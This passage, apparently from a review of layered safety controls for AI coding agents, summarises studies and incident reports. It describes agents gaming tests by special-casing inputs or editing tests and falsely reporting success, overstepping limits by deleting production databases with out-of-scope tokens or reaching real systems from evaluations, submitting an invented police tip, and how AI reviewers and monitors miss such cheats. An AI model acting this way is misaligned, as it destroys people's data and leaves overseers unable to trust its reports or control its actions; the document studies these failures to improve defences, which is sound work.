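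In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) varied what the agents had read. They gave four agents 106 real issues from 49 open-source projects with written rules about AI contributions. Some rules add a step, such as running particular tests or disclosing the use of AI. Others require restraint, because the project bans AI-written contributions or reserves a step for a person.

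In 118 valid runs on projects with a ban, no agent declined to contribute because of it. Part of the reason is that agents rarely read rules outside the files that load automatically, opening the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. But even with the exact wording of the ban in AGENTS.md, GPT-5.5 declined in only 3 of 30 runs and the other three agents never did. When a message after the run named the broken clause and asked the agents to withdraw their work, they did so in 13 of 117 cases. The same kind of message raised compliance with the testing rules to between 90% and 100%.

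The user had asked for a fix, so the agent had to choose between the user's request and a third party's policy. The agent may be more likely to obey a prohibition from its own operator. The samples are also small, and thirty runs without a refusal are consistent with a true refusal rate as high as 11.6%.

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of rules, 823 in all, on 500 tasks with four models and two harnesses. Agents that had only a link to the project's documentation broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. A local file listing the rules raised compliance by about nine percentage points and left task success almost unchanged. Most of the rules concern style, documentation and tests, so the 43.1% figure does not measure dangerous behaviour. Human reviewers accepted only 87.2% of a sample from the programs that checked compliance,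 so the improvement is more trustworthy than the 43.1% figure itself.

### Rules that fade during a session

Agents may also stop following a rule they obeyed at first. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents follow prohibitions less reliably as a conversation grows, but continue to follow requirements to add something. An agent that must end each reply with a certain line has its earlier replies as examples, while a prohibition gets no such reinforcement. According to the paper, this explains only part of the difference.

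The harness can also remove a rule through compaction, in which it replaces older messages with a summary when a conversation grows too long. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, then some unrelated work, then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule with the full history, but after one compaction, models broke it in 30% of runs. In a sample of 81 compacted runs, agents broke the rule in 40% of those where the summary had dropped it and in none where the summary had kept it.

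Violations increased far more for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, than for norms that models already follow. But violations of a rule against deleting a production database still rose by 14 points. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, which harnesses normally keep intact. Repeating the rule after each summary brought violations back to zero.

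These were general agents that made one decisive tool call, and the summaries were deliberately short. Violations fell from 28% with 15-word summaries to 7% with 300-word ones. The remedy adds about 47 tokens (word fragments) to the context, so harness developers have little reason to wait for a larger study before adopting it.

However, agents can break a rule even when it stays in their context permanently. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) had agents complete 12 coding tasks in a row under a rule in AGENTS.md, while comments in the code gave reasons to break it. GPT-5 mini was told to skip a repeated login check for speed, but the comments were in favour of more security. By the ninth task, it was breaking the rule in every run. Agents followed rules that favoured security much more consistently, which is mildly reassuring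 for safety constraints. But Grok Code Fast 1 disobeyed an instruction to anonymise user records before sending them out when comments described how useful the full data would be. The study used three small models and ten runs per condition.

### Tasks the agent cannot finish

A safety constraint matters most when it prevents the agent from completing its task. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a related situation by adding faults to the machine on which the agent was repairing code. One fault made the source folder read-only, which only a person with higher privileges could fix. The experiment covered 102 repair tasks, twelve kinds of fault and eight models, with 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each.

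When a fault needed outside help, agents had enough evidence that they were stuck after about seven or eight steps. They then made 39 more tool calls on average, and 34% of runs continued until the budget ran out. In 3.9% of runs, the agent attempted something unsafe, such as accessing protected credentials or disabling a test. Every such attempt came after the agent had this evidence.

The researchers then added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that used up the budget fell to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe attempts fell to 0.7%. The benefit depended heavily on the model. One small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, used the tool in only a fifth of the runs that called for it. On a separate set of tasks, reminders from the harness raised that model's handover rate from 16% to 43%. A small drawback was that ten runs gave up on temporary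 faults that would have cleared on a retry.

The results suggest that a prohibition should come with an acceptable way to stop. They do not show whether an agent would respect a barrier it recognised as deliberate, because the obstacles were technical faults rather than policies.

### Tests as a gate

A CI pipeline can block a release whenever a test fails, whether or not the model followed its instructions. A pass is weaker evidence, because code can pass the tests without doing what the developer asked. To measure how often this happens, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, and told agents to follow the specification. No correct solution can pass such a test, so an agent that passes must have cheated. When one expected value was altered, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks set in real repositories,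 but only 2.9% of the short programming puzzles.

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) reran the puzzles with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible versions, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. In all 55 cheats, the agent left the tests alone and wrote code that treated the failing input as a special case. Sixteen of these special cases were in the agent's first attempt, before it had run any test, so repeated failure was not the only cause. Ghosh did not test the newer models on the repository tasks, where cheating had been much more common.

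The table shows how several changes affected cheating. The first five rows are from Zhong and colleagues and the last two from Ghosh.

| Change | Model | Tasks | Cheating, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instruction | GPT-5 | Puzzles | 92% → 1% |
| Stricter instruction | GPT-5 | Repositories | 66% → 54% |
| Option to stop and flag the task | GPT-5 | Repositories | 54% → 9% |
| Option to stop and flag the task | o3 | Repositories | 49% → 12% |
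| Hidden tests | Several | Repositories | Near zero afterwards |
| Notice that an AI reviewer will read the transcript | Sonnet 5.5 | Puzzles | 37% → 13% |
| Instruction not to special-case tests | Sonnet 5.5 | Puzzles | 37% → 2% |

Stricter wording nearly eliminated cheating on the puzzles but made only a modest difference on the repository tasks, which are closer to real work. On those tasks, giving agents the option to stop reduced cheating much more than stricter wording did for the two OpenAI models, but it had far less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests also lowered success on the solvable tasks, because agents learn something from the tests about what the code must do. Making the tests read-only restored that success and prevented agents from editing them, but agents could still write code that handled the tests as special cases.

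### Why a check the agent can edit is not independent

Suppose the online shop has a test that expects an invoice for a customer in Tokyo to carry the date 4 March. The agent's fix produces 3 March, so the test fails. If the agent can edit the test, it can change the expected date to 3 March. The pipeline will then report a pass, which shows only that the agent's code agrees with the agent's test. In the beta-factor model, nearly all the misses then have a common cause, so the test adds almost no evidence beyond the agent's own claim that the work is finished.

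A read-only test prevents that edit, but the agent can still write code that returns 4 March for this one customer. Further tests with other dates, which the agent can't read, would catch this. The agent may also misunderstand the task, for example by subtracting nine hours for Japan instead of adding them, and then write new tests based on the same mistake. All its tests would then pass even though the dates are wrong, and the agent would not have cheated. Somebody else has to write a test from the original requirement to catch this kind of mistake.

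Dhuri (2026) observed something similar in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, in an experiment on a 278-word rules file. One rule asked for idempotency keys, identifiers that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice. Another told the agent to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks did not mention such keys. OpenAI's Codex CLI treated the keys as a requirement. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. The tests it had added did pass, but fewer than half of Dhuri's hidden tests did. Codex scored 67.7% on the hidden tests with the file and 99.0% without it, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

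The 11 steps come from only four small repositories, in which later steps build on earlier ones. The hidden tests also reflect Dhuri's view of which rule should have taken precedence. The case therefore shows how such a failure happens but gives little idea of how often it does.

### How many faults reviewers catch

ImpossibleBench also provides a good test of AI reviewers, because every pass on an impossible task is a known cheat. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models flag cheating in transcripts. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on puzzles, but on tasks in repositories Sonnet 4 caught only 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. The reviewing model accepted some agents' justification that their code was for "backward compatibility". Human reviewers can be swayed in a similar way when they read the agent's explanation first.

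In Ghosh's experiment, Sonnet 5.5 caught all 55 cheats and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. Fixed rules applied to a record of the agent's actions caught only 27 cheats. Sonnet 5.5 had itself produced 47 of the cheats, so using the same model as author and reviewer did no visible harm here. But the cheats were plain special cases in short programs, and the repository results suggest that subtler ones would be harder to catch.

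The experiment also supports asking the agent for a final report, which takes very little effort. When asked, the agents disclosed the special case in all 55 cheats, though Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it unprompted in any of their 52.

The evidence on human reviewers is mostly about how much attention they give. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined proposed changes in open-source AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of it. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the rest, so reviewers seem to be paying less attention to both.

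Less attention does not necessarily lead to more faults. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company that had told staff to double their output. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after submitting an AI-labelled change than after submitting other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they may simply have been busier. The paper calls this result only suggestive because it could not link each fix to the change that had caused the bug.

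Neither study gives the share of faults that human reviewers find. Researchers could measure it by mixing known cheats from ImpossibleBench with honest solutions and asking professional developers to review them. Until then, anyone who includes human review in a calculation of layered defences has to guess its miss rate.

### Responsibility in teams of agents

Companies increasingly split large tasks among several agents, which raises the question of which agent is responsible for the safety of the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams whose members all used the same model. In the two programming tasks, a manager agent divided the work among eight coders. The researchers used five Anthropic models and ran each combination of model and setup about 30 times.

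One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases. The business goal was to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500. The goals conflicted by design. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so any program within budget would miss at least half the cases. The other task was to write a news recommender that avoided misinformation while attracting views, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation.

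Teams usually gave less weight to safety than single agents did. On the sepsis task, teams using Mythos Preview, the most capable model, caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did, and teams using Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 caught a share about 35 points lower. The gaps for the other two models were one and five points. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Results from a model working alone, or in a team on a different task, are therefore poor predictors of how a team will behave.

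The researchers then tried several remedies. In one, the manager named a coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work. The table shows each setup's average improvement over the basic team across the five models, in percentage points.

| Setup | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
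|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with a safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

Combining a lead with a specification was the most reliable approach. A lead alone was enough on the sepsis task but did almost nothing for the recommender. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions stressed safety. Telling every coder to take responsibility for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either.

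To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed the missed patients and tried to fix the problem. Teams did these things less often, since coders tended to keep to their own part, and some who noticed harm ignored it or left it to others. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Statistically, the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task, where the result is not statistically significant. The researchers observed these behaviours and did not assign them at random, so even the sepsis figure does not prove that they caused the gap.

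The specification, by contrast, hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, but it seems to have made their individual decisions more cautious.

In another experiment, agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom made unethical requests. Teams using the older Opus 4.1 scored lower on ethics than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their scores above the single agent's. Another model assigned these scores.

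These experiments all test roles among agents, not human institutions. The coders already had the tools to edit shared files, so appointing a safety lead mainly meant giving one model different instructions. The experiment didn't reproduce the conditions a human safety officer works under, such as having limited time, answering to managers and possibly having to oppose colleagues over a deadline. The results support naming a safety lead and writing a specification when several agents share a task. They are much weaker evidence about the policies without owners that Carlucci and colleagues found in AI companies' published plans.

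### Comparing layers directly

Most of these experiments change one layer and hold the others fixed. They can show that a rule works better in the system message than in an ordinary message, but not whether a company would gain more by replacing the rule with a database permission. Zhong and colleagues come closest to such a comparison by varying both the instructions and the agent's access to the tests, but they did not test different combinations of the two to see how they interact.

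Dhuri set out to compare a rules file with a gate, a filter that blocks forbidden requests to a mock service. An error in the experiment's script applied the gate to every run at three of the study's four boundaries, with or without the rules file. Agents attempted something forbidden in 2 of 45 runs with the file and 3 of 45 without it, and the gate blocked every attempt. The file's effect without a gate therefore remains unknown.

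Fixing the script would not have been enough, because attempts were so rare. By the usual statistical formula, an experiment would need about 670 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that a file had halved the rate of attempts from 3 in 45. It would also have to test the same constraint as an instruction, as a harness rule and as a permission, separately and together, because the value of one control depends on the others. For example, an instruction not to delete customer records may prevent many losses when the agent has full access to the database, but none when its account is read-only.

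## Reports of individual failures

An agent in everyday use works under all the layers at once, so reports of real failures can show how the layers combined. The six cases below follow the questions of CAST, the accident-investigation method introduced earlier: which constraint the system broke, which controller was responsible for enforcing it, what that controller could observe, which other layers could have enforced it, and what changed afterwards. Most of the accounts come from people with a stake in who is blamed, and none is a full investigation.

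### Replit and the declared freeze

Replit is a service that uses an agent to write software and also hosts the result. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application on it and posting about his progress on X. He said he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent then ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

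The freeze was stated only in the conversation, so it depended entirely on the model to follow it. Neither the harness nor the database had any record of it. Lemkin could read the agent's reports, but he complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze.

The freeze would have been easy to enforce in the harness or the database, both of which Replit ran. Either could have refused every change while a switch was set, without having to know the purpose of a change, as judging whether a deletion is legitimate can require. Replit could also have kept the agent's development work away from live data, whether or not a freeze was in effect.

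Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, make backups easier to restore, and add a planning mode in which the agent can discuss the code without changing it. The first two changes are in the execution environment and the third is in the harness. Lemkin recovered his data with a rollback that the agent had told him would not work.

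### PocketOS and the token for changing domains

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. A little over 30 hours later, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

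The agent was working on a routine task in staging, PocketOS's test environment, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. In a file unrelated to the task, it found an access token that Crane had created for adding and removing web domains. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database.

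On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the sequence of events but differ on several points that affect where the blame and the fix belong.

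| Point | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| The data | Three months of records gone; Railway cannot say whether it can recover them | Railway has recovered all of it |
| The token | Every token has full authority, and Railway gave no warning of this | Narrower tokens existed, but the steps for creating one did not make the choice obvious |
| The backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they went with it | The deletion made them look unavailable; Railway also keeps separate copies offsite |
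| The deletion | Immediate, with no confirmation | Immediate through the API; the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo it |

(An API is the interface through which programs, as opposed to people clicking on a page, send requests to a service.)

#### Whether the data came back

Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware reported that the restoration was apparently complete and quoted a post in which Crane shared the news. Crane's first account, and many of the summaries based on it, were written before the outcome was known. For example, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident database entry dated 27 April, lists significant data loss along with a 30-hour outage. The outage and the manual work were real, but the data loss was temporary.

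Abdelwahab does not specify which copy Railway used. If it was the offsite copy, a control intended for hardware failures and natural disasters saved the data from an agent, because the customer's token could not reach that copy. PocketOS could not have relied on this, since for more than a day Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

#### Who could have stopped the deletion

The agent broke the constraint used as an example earlier, that an agent must not destroy production data that nobody can restore. In practice, only the model enforced it. Crane says that Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules both applied. The agent later quoted two of its rules. One told it never to guess, and the other forbade destructive *git* commands, which act on a project's version history. The wording of the second rule didn't cover a request to a hosting company.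 A sensible person would have applied it to the database anyway, but the case suggests that a rule's author shouldn't rely on a model to do so.

Cursor's harness had access to the text of the command, which explicitly included the deletion. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands that could destroy production environments. He does not say whether Cursor was set to ask for approval before running commands, so it is hard to tell whether the harness failed or had nothing to enforce.

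Railway's server received a valid token, the name of an operation and the identifier of a volume, and it handled the request as it would have handled one from an automated build. The server had no information showing that an agent had sent the request, or that the token's owner had meant the token only for domains. It could have delayed the deletion without that information, as the dashboard already did.

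The dispute about tokens is partly about what "scope" means. Railway limits where its account, workspace and project tokens work, while Crane wanted to limit what a token can do. A project token restricted to staging would have protected the production volume. But a token for managing production domains has to work in production, and limiting only where it works might still have let it delete a volume there. Abdelwahab also describes a fourth option with granular permissions, meant for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.

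PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach and stored a copy of its data with another company. Crane says he would never have kept the token on file if he had known what it could do. He was also wrong about the backups, understandably, because Railway's *Backups* documentation presented the feature, which runs on daily, weekly or monthly schedules, as a way to recover anything stored in a volume. Only after the incident did he find the warning that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

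Railway had information that could have prompted an earlier fix. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, a customer asks for help recovering a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applies only to the dashboard. So support staff knew about this gap, and the API's documentation described it. The next step in CAST would be to find out whether such reports reached anyone with the authority to redesign the API.

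#### What Railway changed

By 1 May, Railway (2026) had extended the dashboard's 48-hour deletion delay to the API, a change it attributed to this incident. It also delayed the deletion of backups. Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion but had no time to intervene. The new delay would have left more than 47 hours after that alert to stop the deletion.

Abdelwahab writes that the issue can't happen again. That is fair for whole volumes, but the delay does not cover an agent that uses a database password to delete every row inside one. Railway promised only to review how it presents the choice of tokens. The same post recommends Railway's own connection for agents, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. This is an improvement over a permanent token in a file, although an agent can still make a bad decision with an approved tool.

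### Kiro and the misconfigured role

The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in December 2025, but Amazon disputes much of the report. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter and said the interruption lasted 13 hours. One of them said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* repeats the newspaper's claim that the agent had decided to "delete and re-create" the environment it was working on.

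In a public reply, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. Amazon said the interruption affected one service, a tool for analysing cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. It called the newspaper's report of a second event at AWS "entirely false". It also argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool, with or without AI, or through a manual action.

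Amazon's explanation is sound about the permissions. If the role allowed somebody to delete a production environment by mistake, a tired engineer or a faulty script could have done the same damage as the agent, and a narrower role would have stopped all three. Replacing the agent with a better one would not have changed the role's permissions.

But the role explains only why the deletion was possible, not why a person or agent chose to delete a working environment. Amazon's reply neither confirms nor denies that Kiro made that choice. Gizmodo objects that although a person could have made the same error, an agent made it this time. Under STAMP, both points can be true, since a loss can involve both a bad command and a permission that let it through. One incident can't show whether agents issue such commands more often than engineers do. Amazon's internal report on the cause might show what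 the agent did, but AWS has not published it.

The constraint was that nothing should remove a production environment without proper authority. The role's permissions enforced it in the execution environment. The permission system had access to the requester's identity and the requested operation, but the role's configuration made the request appear legitimate. A harness that required approval for deletions could have caught the request, provided that the engineers had not switched approval off or approved the deletion without reviewing it.

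Amazon says it added numerous safeguards and names one, mandatory peer review for production access. This adds a check by a second person at the organisation layer before the work starts. It should catch a role that grants too much access if the reviewer examines what the role permits. A reviewer who checks only that the engineer has a good reason for wanting access could approve the same misconfiguration.

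### Amazon Q and the automatic release

A coding agent is itself software, so its release pipeline also belongs in the control structure. In July 2025, an attacker added malicious code to Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that runs inside Visual Studio Code, and AWS shipped that code to users in version 1.84.0.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the compromise to a token in the extension's build configuration that had excessive permissions. The token let the attacker write to the extension's public code repository, and the next release automatically included the repository's contents. According to a companion bulletin (AWS, 2025), the attacker got the token because the build service could run builds on changes proposed by strangers, and a malicious change could expose the build's credential.

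The constraint here was that only code approved by an authorised person may reach users. The CI pipeline was responsible for enforcing it, but could check only that the code had been added with a valid credential, so it could not distinguish the token's owner from a thief.

Two other controls could have prevented the release. The build only needed to read the source code, so it could have used a read-only token, which nobody could have used to plant anything. Alternatively, the release step could have required a named person to approve every change since the previous version. The model layer played no part in the failure, so better training of the assistant would not have prevented it.

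By luck, the malicious code contained a syntax error that kept it from running, so its failure is not evidence that any layer worked. The error suggests that no automated test had executed the code before AWS released it.

AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code, issued version 1.85.0 and withdrew the bad version from distribution. Copies already on developers' machines stayed there until their owners updated them, so recalling the release was much harder than stopping it would have been. The bulletin on the extension does not mention any change to the automatic release step. AWS may well have changed that step without announcing it, but the published fixes only limit who can get in and do not address what happens if an attacker still gets in.

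### Evaluations with an open internet connection

AI companies test how dangerous a model's hacking skills are by having it attack practice systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four of these tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to other organisations. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration left it connected to the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests.

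The execution environment was supposed to keep the attack inside the practice network, and several other safeguards had been relaxed or designed on the assumption that it did. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released versions, which is normal in such tests, and their instructions wrongly described where they were running. A single wrong setting therefore weakened several layers together, a clear example of a common-cause failure.

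Nobody noticed the incidents quickly. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have had internet access, and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. That search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident from January, about seven months earlier. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

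By the end of August, Anthropic had deployed a classifier, an AI model trained to recognise attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags either one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This control belongs in the harness, but it can still miss such behaviour because it relies on a model's judgement.

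Anthropic also reviewed recent internal evaluations of models it had not yet released. In those run inside its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking out of the sandbox to reach forbidden resources. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, but none of these had compromised systems outside the sandbox. A deterministic control would complement the classifier. Before each evaluation, a script could try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and cancel the run if it succeeded.

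### Claude's actions on public websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a further group of cases that it considers much less severe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody's server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
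- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used outside web services to get round limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It has left out the organisations' names and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so an outside analyst cannot reconstruct each control loop.

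The best documented case involves a form submitted to a local police department. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 used the form to send a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall somebody who matched the description and leaving the name and contact fields blank.

The constraint was that an agent must not take unauthorised or deceptive actions on other people's systems. For the police form, only the model could have enforced it, because only the model had the information that the content was invented. The harness could observe that the agent was submitting a form, but that is ordinary for a web-browsing agent. The police site accepts anonymous tips from anyone and had no way to tell that this one came from a program with nothing to report.

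The fetch tool is different because the harness did include a limit, but the limit covered only some ways of making a request. The cases with tokens and fees involve another controller, the site's owner, who had set the restriction. An evaluator has no authority over how well an outside organisation enforces its own rules.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This changes the execution environment but not the model. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic cannot reliably control its AI agents* (Syzov, 2026), Anthropic explained the decision partly by acknowledging that its alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developer intends, was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and using a computer. The company plans to keep the suspension in place until it is confident that it can control its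 agents.

The measure fits the problem well because an agent with no live connection cannot submit a form to the police, even if it chose to, and nobody has to list every form it should avoid. It also makes evaluations of web research less realistic, since they now have to use recorded or simulated sites. The disclosure also covers internal use, and agents that staff use for daily work still need other controls when they go online. The earlier incidents happened in evaluations that were supposed to have no internet access, so the suspension works only if somebody verifies that the connection is off.

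### What an agent's explanation is worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had carried out the PocketOS deletion, it answered that it had guessed when it should have checked, and it listed the principles it had violated. This answer is not evidence of what caused the deletion, although Crane calls it a confession and treats it as the agent's testimony.

The model generated its answer after the event, from material that included the rules, the deletion and a question from an angry owner. A model could easily produce an apology organised around broken rules from that material, whatever had led to the deletion. Some of its statements can be checked against other records, such as that nobody had asked for the deletion. But no log records the agent's process model at the time, including whether it assumed the command would affect only staging. The agent's claim that it did may be true, but the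 claim itself is weak evidence.

The answer also makes the rules look better than they were. The agent admitted to violating every principle it had been given, but the only rule on destructive actions that it quoted was about git commands. An investigator who accepted the admission would conclude that the model disobeyed adequate instructions, and would miss the more useful finding that this rule did not mention the hosting provider.

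An agent's explanations can also be wrong about plain facts. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that was still there. It is safer to check the state of the system directly before acting on an agent's account of it.

Asking an agent about a failure is still useful. In Ghosh's experiment on impossible tests, agents that had cheated disclosed it every time when asked for a final report. Such a report helps people find out what an agent did, because somebody can then look at the code, but finding out why the agent did it requires a different kind of evidence.

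Anthropic's assessment of the cybersecurity incidents tested an obvious explanation, that Claude had believed it was in a simulation, as its instructions said. Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real and let the model continue from there. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even while acknowledging a greater possibility of real-world harm. Belief in a simulation therefore can't fully explain that model's behaviour, although one edited transcript is limited evidence for any broader conclusion.

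Someone with the PocketOS session log could run the same kind of test by replaying the session many times against a dummy server from the moment the credential failed. They could label the volume as production in half the runs and count the deletions with and without the label. If the label made a large difference, that would support the agent's explanation that it made a wrong assumption. Crane's post includes the agent's answer but not the session log.

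### Where each fix went

The table assigns each constraint to the layer it depended on in practice when the failure occurred. The last column lists only fixes the companies announced. None of these changed a model, but this is weak evidence against training as a remedy, because a company can change a permission within days, while retraining takes longer and may never appear in an incident report.

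| Failure | Constraint | Layer that held it | Layer of the later fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Change nothing during the freeze | Model | Execution environment (separate databases, easier restore); harness (planning mode) |
| PocketOS | Do not destroy production data that nobody can restore | Model | Execution environment (48-hour delay on deletions) |
| Kiro | Do not remove a production environment without authority | Execution environment | Organisation (peer review for production access) |
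| Amazon Q | Release only approved code | CI pipeline | CI pipeline (new build credentials, bad version withdrawn) |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations | Keep attacks inside the practice network | Execution environment | Harness (classifier that blocks tool calls) |
| Anthropic's October cases | Take no unauthorised action on other people's systems | Model, with some limits in the harness | Execution environment (no live internet in internal evaluations) |

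## Collections of incidents and surveys of developers

Journalists and companies mostly write about unusual cases, so six well-publicised failures cannot show which layers fail most often. Several groups have therefore collected larger numbers of incidents and sorted them by cause. Others have surveyed developers or analysed their use of coding agents, which gives some idea of how people treat safeguards when nothing is going wrong.

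### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving AI agents that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. A search of 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures, court records and press reports, produced 602 candidates, and merging duplicates removed 115.

Every record needs a source the researchers could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation as evidence of the event. They set aside another 52 leads without this support. A quotation proves only that somebody made a claim, and 30 of the records rest on second-hand reports. One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person, who could see those labels, then checked all 487 records. This check should catch slips, but it cannot show whether two people working separately would have chosen the same labels.

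The most useful labels separate real harm from a demonstration that harm was possible.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that somebody disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

A system based on generative AI took the action itself in only 38 of the 92 failures without an attacker, the group that seems most relevant to a coding agent that deletes data by mistake, as at Replit. Of those 38 failures, 34 caused real harm. The 38 cover every type of software agent, so fewer than 38 involve coding agents. The paper's totals imply that about 44 of the other failures involve physical machines, such as robots, that run without generative AI.

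Even so, these studies show a gap in how researchers test agents. Kumar and colleagues compared their catalogue with the InjecAgent benchmark and found that all 1,054 of the benchmark's cases are prompt injections delivered through a tool's output. Most of the tests of tool-call rules described earlier have the same limitation. A system could stop every planted instruction and still let an agent delete the wrong database on its own. Kumar and colleagues suggest testing for such failures by varying the workload, the permissions and the state of the system without adding hostile text.

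### Why the registry cannot rank controls

Harm occurred in 87 of the 92 cases, but this is not a failure rate, because cases where an agent nearly deletes a database or a permission stops it rarely make the news. Suppose one control stops 9,990 of 10,000 dangerous commands and another stops 10 of 20. If every failure became public, a registry would list ten failures for each, although the first control is far better.

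The records also contain little information about controls. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not describe what happened to any safeguard. None of the records establishes the agent's level of access to its tools, and too few cover its authority or whether the damage was reversible. An analyst would need these facts to decide whether a narrower credential would have prevented the loss.

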